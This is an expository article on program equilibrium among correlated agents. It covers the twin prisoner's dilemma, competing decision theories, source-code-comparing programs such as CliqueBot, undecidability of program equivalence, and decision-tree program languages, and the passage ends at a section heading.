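# Program equivalence among correlated agents written in a fixed language

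## Copies, programs and what it means to be the same agent

Two agents are correlated when one's decision depends on the other's, or carries information about it, although neither decision causes the other. The usual example is a pair of copies, such as two people who reason in exactly the same way or two computers running the same software, each facing the same choice in a separate room. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether such a correlation should change what an agent does. Part of the difficulty is that "the same reasoning" is vague when applied to people. For programs written in one fixed language, it has several exact meanings, which game theorists, logicians and computer scientists have used to prove theorems about when programs cooperate, nearly always in the same small game.

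### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 0 instead of −1 against a defector), so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It leaves each player with 0, when both could have had 2 by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have regarded it as a counterexample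 to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

Suppose the other player is an exact copy. J. V. Howard gave an argument for cooperating in 1988, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes at length and traces back to Anatol Rapoport. Row reasons that Column is very like her and in the same situation, so he will decide whatever she decides, much as two good students who add up the same figures get the same total. This rules out the two outcomes in which the players choose differently. They will get 2 each if they cooperate and 0 each if they defect, so she should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality, and *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies it to opponents who are merely similar enough that one's own cooperation makes theirs more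 likely. Howard's Row and Column are alike because both are perfectly rational, but exact copies will decide alike even if they aren't rational, because they share the same bad habits.

In the classic reply, *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) held that defecting is rational however alike the two players are, and however certain they are of deciding alike. The copy's choice is causally independent of the player's own, so whether or not the copy cooperates, a player who defects gets 1 more than she would have by cooperating. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if it predicted that the player would leave a visible thousand dollars alone. Lewis argued that a copy in the next room is one kind of predictive process, so the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

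He also worked out how good the copy has to be before the two ways of reasoning recommend different choices. The agent estimates the chance that the two choices match given that she cooperates, and the chance that they match given that she defects. Expected value favours cooperation when the average of these estimates exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of what a player gains by defecting to what she gains from the other's cooperation. With Lewis's thousand and million, the threshold is 0.5005, just above chance. In the table above, defecting gains 1 and the other's cooperation is worth 3, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3. An exact copy easily exceeds this threshold, and a fairly poor copy would too.

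### The copy case as a program

Writing the situation down as code makes the disagreement easier to locate:

```
def copy_game(policy):
    mine   = policy()
    theirs = policy()
    return payoff(mine, theirs)
```

Here `policy` is a program that takes no input and returns C or D, and `payoff` looks up the result in the table. The game calls the same program twice, so if the policy is deterministic, `copy_game` can return only 2 or 0, never the 3 or −1 that are also in the table. Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about which part of the program an agent should imagine changing when she asks what would happen if she defected.

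An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) imagines changing her own act and whatever that act causes. In the code, she replaces the line `mine = policy()` with `mine = D` and leaves the next line unchanged. If she thinks the copy cooperates with probability q, her expected payoff is 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from cooperating and 3q from defecting, so she defects whatever q is. Her copy does the same, and both get 0. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write the rule as choosing the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a)). Here V is the payoff, and Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets a variable directly and updates only the variables it causally affects.

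Evidential decision theory (EDT) drops the operator and maximises E(V | Act = a). The evidential agent considers the policies she might have, keeps the runs in which `mine` is C, and sees that `theirs` is also C in all of them. Cooperation is worth 2 and defection 0, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Wolfgang Spohn, note that this rule requires each act to have a nonzero probability. An agent already certain that she will defect cannot condition on cooperating, so she defects.

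Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, restores the intervention but applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure. The agent chooses the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)), where P is her beliefs, G is her map of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G) is the procedure's output given P and G. In the code, she changes what `policy` returns, which changes both lines together. The comparison is again 2 against 0, so she cooperates.

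So EDT and FDT agree here, but for different reasons, which lead to different choices in other cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people like smoking and gives them cancer. An agent following standard EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion (some refined versions of EDT avoid this). Agents following CDT or FDT smoke. Unlike a copy, the lesion does not compute the agent's decision.

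An agent that considers only ordinary causes will not be led to cooperate with its twin by choosing a policy in advance instead of a single act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains why using *mechanised* causal graphs, which give an agent's decision rule its own node. The agent's policy has no physical effect on the twin's, so choosing a cooperative policy leaves the twin's unchanged. The FDT agent cooperates because her model treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of hers.

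Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one has a method for working out logical dependencies from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. A related problem is that a deterministic function that returns C on some input does so necessarily, so asking what would follow if it returned D means reasoning about an impossibility. Neither problem is serious in `copy_game`. The function accepts any policy as its argument, so one can evaluate it on "always C" and on "always D", and the dependence is visible because the name `policy` occurs twice.

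But the third line could instead be `theirs = other_policy()`, where a stranger wrote `other_policy` independently and it happens to give the same answer as `policy` in all circumstances. Substituting a new `policy` then no longer changes the other player's answer. Yet the link between the two answers seems as strong as before. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. To see the link, an agent would have to recognise that two different program texts compute the same function.

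When copies randomise, the policy they share must be distinguished from the draw each one makes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 post about training a language model by reward, describes a model playing against a copy with the same weights and the same prompt. The two have effectively the same probability of cooperating, but they draw their answers independently. With the payoffs used here, a policy that cooperates with probability p earns 2p² − p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p) on average, or 2p, so the best shared policy is still to cooperate always. But an agent who knows p exactly learns nothing about the copy's draw from her own, so conditioning on her draw gives her no reason to cooperate. Her draw is evidence about the copy's only to the extent that she is unsure of p.

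### A copy who cannot see you, and a program that can

In `copy_game` the policy has no input. Neither copy observes the other, and all that connects them is that both run the same program. A program game is a different situation, although discussions of cooperation between copies often run the two together:

```
def program_game(p, q):
    a = p(text_of(q))
    b = q(text_of(p))
    return payoff(a, b), payoff(b, a)
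```

Two players each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an action, and the actions determine the payoffs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls this an open-source game. The idea relies on a program being both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, an observation that Tennenholtz credited to John von Neumann in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A player can therefore write "I will cooperate if you will" as a line of code with a definite effect.

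Tennenholtz's solution concept, the program equilibrium, is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the moves are programs. Let U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) be the two players' payoffs when the first submits p and the second submits q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p′, q) ≤ U₁(p, q) for every program p′ and U₂(p, q′) ≤ U₂(p, q) for every program q′. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, because no program earns more than 0 against one that always defects. Two copies of CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact textual copy of itself, form another, in which each player gets 2.

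The definition makes sense only if every permitted program returns an action against every other, which rules out some programs. For example, if one player's rule is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite", no pair of actions satisfies both, and programs that try to carry out these rules by running each other may never stop. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by using a language without loops. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the permitted sets of programs as those in which each program halts when run on any other.

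Duclaux and colleagues also show most clearly what reading source code contributes. In their model, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text, and the modeller decides how much that belief reveals. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit and any action she might prefer, some other program takes that action and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that when both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither player randomises) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The extreme case is when programs receive no information about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma this leaves only mutual defection, because a player whose program cooperates can replace it with one that defects and gain 1 without changing the opponent's action.

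This does not refute the copy argument, because the test for equilibrium replaces one program and holds the other fixed, whereas `copy_game` uses a single program for both players. The theorem is about players who choose separately. Lewis and the functional decision theorists disagree about whether an agent with a copy should think of herself as choosing separately, and an equilibrium theorem cannot settle that question.

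Causal decision theory is enough for a person who submits a program to a program game. The other program takes her program's text as input, so her choice causes the other program's action in the ordinary sense. Against CliqueBot, a causal decision theorist will submit CliqueBot if she can, because she then gets 2, while any other submission gets her at most 0. The old dispute about decision theory returns only from the standpoint of the program itself, when the opponent already has its text but it has not yet acted. Barasz and colleagues have this situation in mind when they compare the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem.

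### Three ways for two programs to be the same

The strictest kind of sameness is textual identity: the same source code, character for character.

```
P(x): return C
Q(x): return C
R(x): return   C
```

Apart from the labels before the colon, P and Q are textually identical, but R contains two extra spaces. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, recall Howard's observation that adding spaces produces a player of a different "type". They distinguish the text of a program from its meaning, the function that the text defines, and many texts can share one meaning.

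Functional equivalence is sameness of that function. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, whatever their text.

```
P(x): return C
Q(x): if 6288 + 1048 = 7336 then return C else return D
R(x): if length(x) is even then return C else return C
```

All three always cooperate. Here x is the opponent's source code, so "every input" means every opponent, including ones that nobody will ever write.

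Often it is enough for two programs to be equivalent within a class, which means that they play the same way against every member of a stated class of opponents.

```
P(x): return C
Q(x): if length(x) > 1000 then return D else return C
Class: all opponents with at most 1000 characters
```

Inside the class P and Q never differ. Against a longer opponent they do.

Textual identity implies functional equivalence, which implies equivalence within any class. The first implication depends on a fixed language, since the same string can mean different things to different interpreters. Even in a fixed language, identical programs can act differently when they receive different inputs. In Tennenholtz's general construction, all players submit the same text, which consults the player's own number, and the players then carry out different parts of a common plan. The copy argument needs much less than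 full equivalence, because the two programs only have to agree on the one input they actually receive, which is equivalence within a class of one. An agent may still have no way of knowing that they agree.

Functional equivalence does not guarantee equal treatment either. Barasz and colleagues describe two programs, FairBot and JustBot, which each cooperate if and only if they can prove that their opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot is thus checking how the opponent treats it, while JustBot is checking how the opponent treats another program. Because the condition is the same, they respond identically to every opponent. But their source code differs, and an opponent may read it. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code will receive cooperation from both programs and exploit JustBot by defecting against it.

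Barasz and colleagues use a provable version of functional equivalence, which they call behavioural equivalence. Agents X and Y are behaviourally equivalent if, for every agent Z, Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) proves that X cooperates with Z exactly when Y does. For programs that always halt, requiring a proof changes nothing, because Peano Arithmetic can reproduce any finite computation step by step. But their agents are logical formulas and need not be computable. One such agent cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic contains a contradiction. Assuming it contains none, this agent defects against everyone, just like a program that always defects. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the agent defects, so the two are not behaviourally equivalent.

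### Why no algorithm decides functional equivalence

An agent looking for copies of itself could use a test that reports whether two programs are functionally equivalent. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that no such test exists for programs in general. A short proof shows that none exists for program games either, even though every program in such a game must return an action and so cannot run forever.

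Let M be any computing machine, started with no input. Build from it the following program:

```
P(x): run M for as many steps as x has characters
      if M has halted by then, return D
      otherwise, return C
```

P always halts, since x is a finite text and P simulates only that many steps. Compare it with the program that always cooperates.

Suppose M never halts. Then, however long x is, the simulation ends with M still running, and P returns C. So P is functionally equivalent to "always cooperate".

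Suppose instead that M halts after t steps. Then P returns D on every x with t or more characters. Such opponents exist because one can pad any program with spaces or comments. So P is not equivalent to "always cooperate".

P is therefore functionally equivalent to "always cooperate" exactly when M never halts. A mechanical procedure constructs P from M, so an algorithm that decided functional equivalence could also decide, for every machine, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can do this, so no algorithm can decide functional equivalence, even among programs that always return an answer.

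If two such programs differ, running both on every possible text in order of length will eventually show it, but if they are equivalent, the search never ends. Searching for a proof of equivalence doesn't always work either. Suppose a proof system proved every true statement of the form "P always cooperates" and no false one. We could then run M while searching through the proofs, and eventually either M would halt or we would find a proof that it never does. That would again solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any sound proof system, there is some machine M that never halts even though the system cannot prove that its P always cooperates. This is true even though proving that P cooperates with any single opponent is a routine calculation. A program that cooperates only with opponents it can prove equivalent to itself will therefore refuse to cooperate with some that are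 equivalent.

### Smaller languages and shorter lists of opponents

The proof relies on the language being able to simulate any machine and on opponents having no length limit. Removing either condition can make the question decidable.

If each program is a finite-state machine, a finite check can determine whether two programs are functionally equivalent across infinitely many inputs. Such a machine reads its opponent's text one character at a time, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, and acts according to the state in which it finishes. When a machine with m states and one with n states read the same text side by side, the pair can be in at most m × n joint states. One can therefore list every joint state that some text leads to and check whether the two machines would act differently in any of them. If they would not, they are functionally equivalent.

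A small addition to a language can make equivalence undecidable. Loop programs work on whole numbers held in registers. They can set a register to zero, add one to it, copy it, or repeat a block of instructions the number of times given by a register's value when the loop starts. They always halt. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) gives a method for deciding equivalence when no loop contains another loop, and shows that no such method exists once loops may be nested two deep. Two levels are enough to simulate a machine for x steps, so the proof above applies.

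A few years later Beck, working in Karlsruhe, found that without nesting, equivalence remains decidable if the language allows the instruction "subtract one", but becomes undecidable if it also allows adding two registers. Repeating an addition in a loop gives multiplication, and a language with multiplication can express polynomial equations in whole numbers. One can therefore write a program that returns 1 if its inputs solve a given equation and 0 otherwise. This program is equivalent to "always return 0" exactly when the equation has no solution, and no algorithm can decide that for all equations.

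The other remedy is to keep the language and shorten the list of opponents. If the class has n members and both programs halt against each of them, 2n runs are enough to decide whether the programs are equivalent within the class. For the program P built from M, limiting opponents to 1000 characters means we only need to know whether M halts within 1000 steps, rather than whether it ever halts, and we can find out by running it. This works in principle for every length limit, but the lists grow quickly. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters, so a usable list has to be far smaller than "all programs up to a reasonable size". Two programs that agree on the whole list may still differ against an opponent left off it.

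All of this assumes that the programs are available to compare. Whether a person or a company runs any single program is disputable. When the source code is available, comparing two programs' texts character by character is a finite task in any language, which is why the earliest programs built to cooperate with their own copies compared texts rather than the functions the programs compute.

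## Programs that compare source text

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is the oldest program known to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without being exploited. Several people discovered it independently. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld recalls that the setting dates from about 1984 and that later papers reinvented it about three times.

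The economist R. Preston McAfee reached the result first, in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard (1988) reached it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was about to be printed. He wanted to examine Rapoport's argument for cooperation without defining rationality, so he replaced the players with programs. He took the idea of players with their Gödel numbers (whole numbers that encode a program's text) written on their foreheads from the game theorist Ken Binmore. Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore himself thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational.

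Ariel Rubinstein described the program again in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), a book on players with limited powers of reasoning. Tennenholtz reached the same idea in 2004 by considering internet commerce, where software agents were already bidding in auctions for their owners. Howard had called the strategy MIRROR, and Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot.

### How a program can contain its own text

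CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. Tennenholtz's language has built-in names for the players' programs, so his version is the single line "if P1 = P2, cooperate, otherwise defect." In a language without such names, the programmer has to put the text into the program, but can't paste it in, because a program that contained a complete copy of itself and one more instruction would be longer than itself.

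A program can avoid the regress by using one quoted copy of its instructions twice. Howard first gives an algorithm in English that consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other algorithm begins with the quoted text and then repeats it inside quotation marks. The quotation does not have to contain another quotation, so the regress does not start. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text in this way a quine.

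Howard's appendix does the same in 37 lines of BASIC, laid out as follows:

```
 10 linenum = 0
    ... 17 more instructions, ending with 180 STOP
190 DATA linenum = 0
    ... the same 17 instructions, stored as DATA
370 END
```

The computer does not execute a DATA line. It keeps the rest of the line as text for the program to read. The program then checks the opponent's listing line by line:

1. It reads the first stored text, `linenum = 0`, puts the number 10 in front, and compares the result with the opponent's first line.
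2. It works through the other stored texts in the same way, counting up in tens, and so rebuilds its own lines 10 to 180.
3. It returns to the first stored text and goes through them all again, now inserting the word DATA after each number. This rebuilds lines 190 to 360.
4. It builds the last line, `370 END`, and compares that too.

At the first mismatch, the program prints "Different Program" and stops. If every line matches, it prints "Same Program". Replacing these messages with D and C, respectively, gives CliqueBot.

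The same approach works in every general-purpose language, not only BASIC, because of Kleene's second recursion theorem, which *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (Nakayama, 2000) applies to this problem. For any computable function f of two inputs, there is a program e whose output on each input x is f(e, x). A programmer can therefore write a program as though its finished text were already available. For CliqueBot, f(e, x) is C if x = e and D otherwise.

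The proof is Howard's trick in general form. Given any program n that takes two inputs, let s(n) be the one-input program "run n on the text of n and on x". Producing s(n) from n is mechanical. Let m be a program that takes n and x and computes f(s(n), x), and let e be s(m). On input x, e runs m on m and x, which gives f(s(m), x) = f(e, x). The program m corresponds to Howard's instructions, and s(m) to the instructions followed by their quotation.

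Weaker languages may not allow a program to recognize its own source text. A finite-state machine that cooperates with exactly one text of n characters needs more than n states, because it has to keep track of how much of the text it has matched. But a table that lists more than n states is more than n characters long. So no finite-state machine can recognize its own table, and CliqueBot cannot be written in that language unless the rules of the game supply the comparison.

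### Why neither player gains by switching

An exact copy of CliqueBot earns 2 against CliqueBot. CliqueBot defects against any program with different source text, so that program earns 0 if it defects and −1 if it cooperates. If both players use CliqueBot, a player who switches alone therefore loses at least 2, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It cooperates only with a copy of itself, and the copy cooperates back.

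Howard imagined a tournament in which every player plays every other player once. With five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, each CliqueBot plays four copies of itself and scores 8, while each defector scores 0. (Howard's own payoffs give 13 and 9.) In a population of only CliqueBots, a few invaders of another kind score worse than the CliqueBots and die out if reproduction depends on payoff. Howard concluded that the one-shot dilemma has a solution in this setting, and that the solution is very similar to the argument he had started from.

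### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

In game theory, a folk theorem describes all the payoffs a game's equilibria can produce. The classic folk theorems concern repeated games, in which players can punish a defection in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved one for games played once.

It uses two definitions. A player's threat value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her when she makes the best possible reply:

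vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's strategies of uᵢ)

In the prisoner's dilemma the threat value is 0, because a player whose opponent defects can do no better than to defect too. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is individually rational if no player gets less than her threat value. It is feasible if the players can produce it by each choosing a mixed strategy (a probability for each action). By the theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational.

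If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, their expected payoffs in this game are 3q − p and 3p − q. If the first always cooperates and the second does so half the time, they get 0.5 and 2.5. Both payoffs exceed 0, so some pair of programs supports this unequal outcome as an equilibrium, just as other pairs support 2 each and 0 each. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation over the alternatives.

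The proof constructs one program for every player to submit. The program contains a table of each player's agreed strategy and, for each possible deviator i, the strategies the others use to hold i down to vᵢ. It compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its own player's agreed strategy. If player i's text differs, it plays its own player's part in punishing i. A player i who deviates alone therefore gets at most vᵢ, which is no more than she gets under the agreed plan. Punishment needs no second round because the programs compare texts before they act.

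For the converse, suppose an equilibrium gave some player less than her threat value vᵢ. In Tennenholtz's language the other programs can only test whether texts are equal, so they react in the same way to every text that nobody else has submitted. She could work out her best reply to that reaction, write it in a new text, and get at least vᵢ. She would gain by switching, so the original programs were not an equilibrium.

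The programs draw their random actions separately, and Tennenholtz notes that he does not mix whole programs. This limits the payoffs that the theorem guarantees. Suppose two people want to meet but disagree about which of two places is better. If both followed the same coin toss, they would always meet, and each would have an equal chance of getting the place they prefer. Separate draws would sometimes send them to different places, so the theorem does not guarantee the payoff from the shared toss. The limit does not matter in the prisoner's dilemma above, because separate draws already produce every average of the four outcomes.

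Tennenholtz writes that the players may use "any agreed-upon" programming language. The "any" is justified because the construction needs only variable assignment, an if-then-else statement, and a test of whether two files are the same. It does not require predicting what a program will do, so undecidability does not arise. "Agreed-upon" matters more, because the agreement fixes which texts count as moves in the game and ensures that the same text means the same thing for both players.

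Players who have agreed on a language must still agree on a program. Nakayama notes that the recursion theorem yields infinitely many solutions e, so every general-purpose language contains infinitely many CliqueBots, each of which cooperates only with itself. Two players who submit CliqueBots get 2 each if they chose the same one and 0 each if they didn't. If each picks at random from n versions, they match with probability 1/n and expect 2/n each. This coordination problem is easier than the original dilemma, because once the players have settled on a text, neither gains by submitting another. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says that players who can talk beforehand may well manage to agree on one. He thinks it would be very difficult for people who write their programs independently, perhaps at different times and for more complicated tasks.

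### What a single space changes

Two copies of CliqueBot always act alike, because each reads the same text and, in a deterministic language, identical programs give the same output on the same input. Programs with different texts may or may not act alike, but CliqueBot defects whenever the texts differ. Critch (2016) calls the equality test "a fragile condition" for this reason.

If someone adds a space to one instruction in Howard's listing and makes the same change in the matching DATA line, the new program still recognises itself, but it and the original defect against each other. Adding a comment or renaming a variable has the same effect, as does using a different encoding. Barasz and colleagues observe that two CliqueBots with different Gödel numberings would defect against each other even if their programmers had the same program in mind. If ten CliqueBots split into two versions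 of five, each scores 8 in Howard's tournament instead of the 18 it would score if all ten matched.

Daniel Filan, who conducts the AXRP interview, points out that the extra space changes CliqueBot's function as well as its text. The original cooperates only with the original text, and the spaced version only with the spaced text, so the two give different outputs on both inputs. Even a perfect test of functional equivalence would classify them as different.

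A different program can compute the same function as CliqueBot by storing CliqueBot's text as fixed data and cooperating only with opponents whose text matches it. Because this program's own text differs from CliqueBot's, it cooperates with CliqueBot, but CliqueBot defects against it. It also defects against copies of itself. Nakayama calls such programs self-sacrificing.

| Second player's program, against the original CliqueBot | First player gets | Second player gets |
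|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 2 | 2 |
| A CliqueBot with an extra space, which recognises its own text | 0 | 0 |
| A functionally equivalent program with a different text | 3 | −1 |

### Lists, shared parts and normal forms

A programmer can make CliqueBot cooperate with more programs by giving it a list of texts to accept. Barasz and colleagues warn that the list should contain only programs that will cooperate in return, and the last row of the table shows why. If a programmer improves CliqueBot and lists the original, adding the list changes the new program's text, and the original will exploit it. The programs on the list therefore have to list one another. Quining lets them do this without each text containing the other, because each program can store the instructions of both and rebuild whichever listing it needs. Howard mentions a pair, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although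 neither recognises itself. A list still leaves out every program whose author was not part of the plan. Barasz and colleagues also object that all the reasoning about whom to trust happens outside the program.

Howard also suggested programs that look for the subroutine the opponent uses in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate if it matches their own, however much the rest differs. This was partly an answer to the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so are not playing a game. Programs that share only one subroutine are more like twins. The weakness is that the program must establish which subroutine the opponent *uses*, since a defector could include the cooperative subroutine and never call it. A similar problem arises in biology with the "green-beard effect", in which a gene produces both a visible label and kindness towards others with the label.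 A mutant can keep the label but lose the kindness. Howard observed that full textual comparison is safe from such mutants because the label is the gene itself. Comparing only a part is less safe, unless the program can also verify that the part controls the action.

A more systematic fix is to convert both texts to a normal form before comparing them. Let N be a procedure that deletes comments, standardises spacing and renames variables in order of appearance. The program cooperates if N(opponent's text) = N(own text). Two versions that differ only by a space have the same normal form, so they cooperate with each other. They also cooperate with exactly the same opponents, which makes them functionally equivalent. The equilibrium holds as long as N never gives a defector the same normal form as a cooperator.

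In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a conditional, so a procedure that deleted all spaces before comparing programs could treat two that act differently as identical. A procedure that leaves quoted text unchanged will still fail to match two quining CliqueBots that differ only in spacing, because each one's quotation preserves its own spacing.

A careful N still misses rewrites for which it has no rule. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of two people, one of whom writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". A rule for swapped branches would handle this pair but would miss other ways of writing the same test. No computable N can catch every rewrite that preserves a program's function without also merging programs that differ in function, because comparing normal forms would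 then decide functional equivalence, which is undecidable in general.

Nakayama generalises the idea by replacing textual identity with a broader, decidable "kinship" relation between programs. He uses the recursion theorem to prove that some program cooperates with all its kin and defects against everyone else, including programs that recognise a different family. He also proves that such a program cannot be extended to decide whether its opponent is a kinship-recogniser of any family under the same relation.

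Some cooperative programs are not rewrites of CliqueBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers four later designs. Three search for proofs about their opponent, and the fourth usually runs the opponent's program and copies its action. With suitable settings, all four cooperate with one another. CliqueBot defects against all four because its action depends on how the opponent is written, not on what the opponent does. For the same reason, it is not a modal agent, meaning one whose action depends only on what its opponent provably does.

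## Decision-tree programs with conditions on each other's behaviour

CliqueBot turns "I will cooperate if he will" into a condition on the opponent's text. Van der Hoek and colleagues designed a small programming language in which the condition is on the opponent's action instead. Its programs can cooperate with programs whose text is completely different. But some pairs of programs are consistent with more than one outcome, and other pairs with none.

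### From a program's meaning to its behaviour

Van der Hoek and colleagues write ℓ for the text of a program and ⟦ℓ⟧ for its meaning, so two texts are functionally equivalent when ⟦ℓ₁⟧ = ⟦ℓ₂⟧. CliqueBot tests whether ℓ₂ = ℓ₁. The obvious improvement is a program that returns C if ⟦ℓ₂⟧ = ⟦ℓ₁⟧ and D otherwise.

They decided against this because the test is undecidable in general, and they thought it unrealistic to build a function that returns meanings into the language. Even an infallible built-in test would cause trouble, because a program could apply it to itself:

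```
if ⟦my text⟧ = ⟦always cooperate⟧ then return D else return C
```

Suppose a program defects if it has the same meaning as "always cooperate" and cooperates otherwise. If it has the same meaning, it always defects, which gives it a different meaning. If it has a different meaning, it always cooperates, which gives it the same meaning. A language with such a test therefore contains texts with no consistent meaning.

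Their alternative comes from model checking, a technique that engineers use to verify hardware and software. The engineer describes a system as a finite set of states with transitions between them, and writes a requirement in temporal logic, which adds words such as "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. An algorithm then checks whether the system meets the requirement. Van der Hoek and colleagues sketch a program that would use this method to check whether the opponent's program cooperates when given both players' texts. The program would only need to determine what the opponent does in the present encounter, which is much less than the whole function the opponent's program computes. Checking programs in a full programming language would still have been very complex, so they replaced programs with decision trees.

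### The language

A program for one round of the prisoner's dilemma is a tree with two branches:

```
start --- if Φ ---> C
      \-- else ---> D
```

The player cooperates if the condition Φ holds and defects otherwise. A program for several rounds has one level of branches for each round, and each fork has its own condition. The trees are finite, so they can describe only games with a fixed number of rounds.

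The basic conditions name a player and an action, as in "player 2 cooperates". A programmer can combine them with "not", "and" and "or", and can apply operators meaning "at the next step", "now or later", "at the previous step" and "now or earlier". A condition may concern any player, including the one whose program contains it. The language evaluates each condition one step before the action it controls, so "at the next step" refers to the round the players are about to play.

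Some familiar strategies depend only on earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Copy-Now depends on the current round, cooperating if and only if the opponent cooperates in that round. Unforgiving-Ever defects in every round if the opponent defects in any round, including future rounds.

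Copy-Now and Unforgiving-Ever cannot observe the opponent's action and then respond, since the opponent has not acted yet and may be waiting on them. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore consider every combination of paths through the players' trees, one path per player, instead of running the programs. A combination is a coherent outcome, whatever its payoffs, if the condition on every branch taken is true in that combination. In a coherent outcome, each player does what her program prescribes, given what all the players do.

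### Coherent outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players submit Copy-Now for a single round. If both cooperate, both conditions are true, so both programs prescribe cooperation. If both defect, both conditions are false, so both programs prescribe defection. If only player 1 cooperates, her condition is false, so her program prescribes defection even though she cooperated. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both coherent, and nothing in the programs favours either.

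Other conditions give anything from no coherent outcomes to four. The table gives player 1's action first.

| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always) | (never) | CD |
| (always) | player 1 cooperates | CC |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | CC, DD |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| player 1 defects | (any condition) | none |
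| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | CC, DC, DD |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | CC, CD, DC, DD |

The program "cooperate if and only if I defect" contradicts itself, so it has no coherent outcome against any opponent. The program "cooperate if and only if I cooperate" is consistent with any action its player takes.

These results follow from listing the outcomes that each program accepts, meaning those in which its own player does what it prescribes. Copy-Now accepts CC and DD, and "Always cooperate", submitted by player 1, accepts CC and CD. The coherent outcomes are those on both programs' lists. A one-round condition is either true or false in each of the four outcomes, so there are 16 possible conditions. Each produces a different list, one for every subset of the four outcomes. Of the 256 possible pairs of programs, 108 have exactly one coherent outcome, 81 have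 none, and 67 have more than one, so most pairs do not determine what happens, even in this small game.

Van der Hoek and colleagues also consider a more elaborate condition, in which a player cooperates if and only if the statement "if I cooperate, he cooperates" is true. They state that CC and DD remain coherent when both players use it. By their own definition, however, only CC is coherent. If a player defects, the statement is true, because in classical logic an if-then statement with a false first half is always true, so her program requires her to cooperate.

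In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of this program can only cooperate, but the program has no coherent outcome against "always defect". If its player cooperates, the condition is false and she should have defected. If she defects, the condition is true and she should have cooperated. The program rules out mutual defection without specifying what to do when the opponent defects anyway.

In games with more than one round, the circular dependence can span rounds, so that an earlier move depends on a later one. Suppose player 1 uses Grim Trigger and player 2 uses Unforgiving-Ever for two rounds. Cooperation throughout is coherent and gives each player 4 in total. Another outcome is also coherent: player 2 defects in both rounds, while player 1 cooperates and then defects. Player 1 defects in round two because player 2 defected in round one, and player 2 defects in round one because player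 1 will defect in round two. Player 1 ends with −1 and player 2 with 3.

### What the language gains over comparing texts

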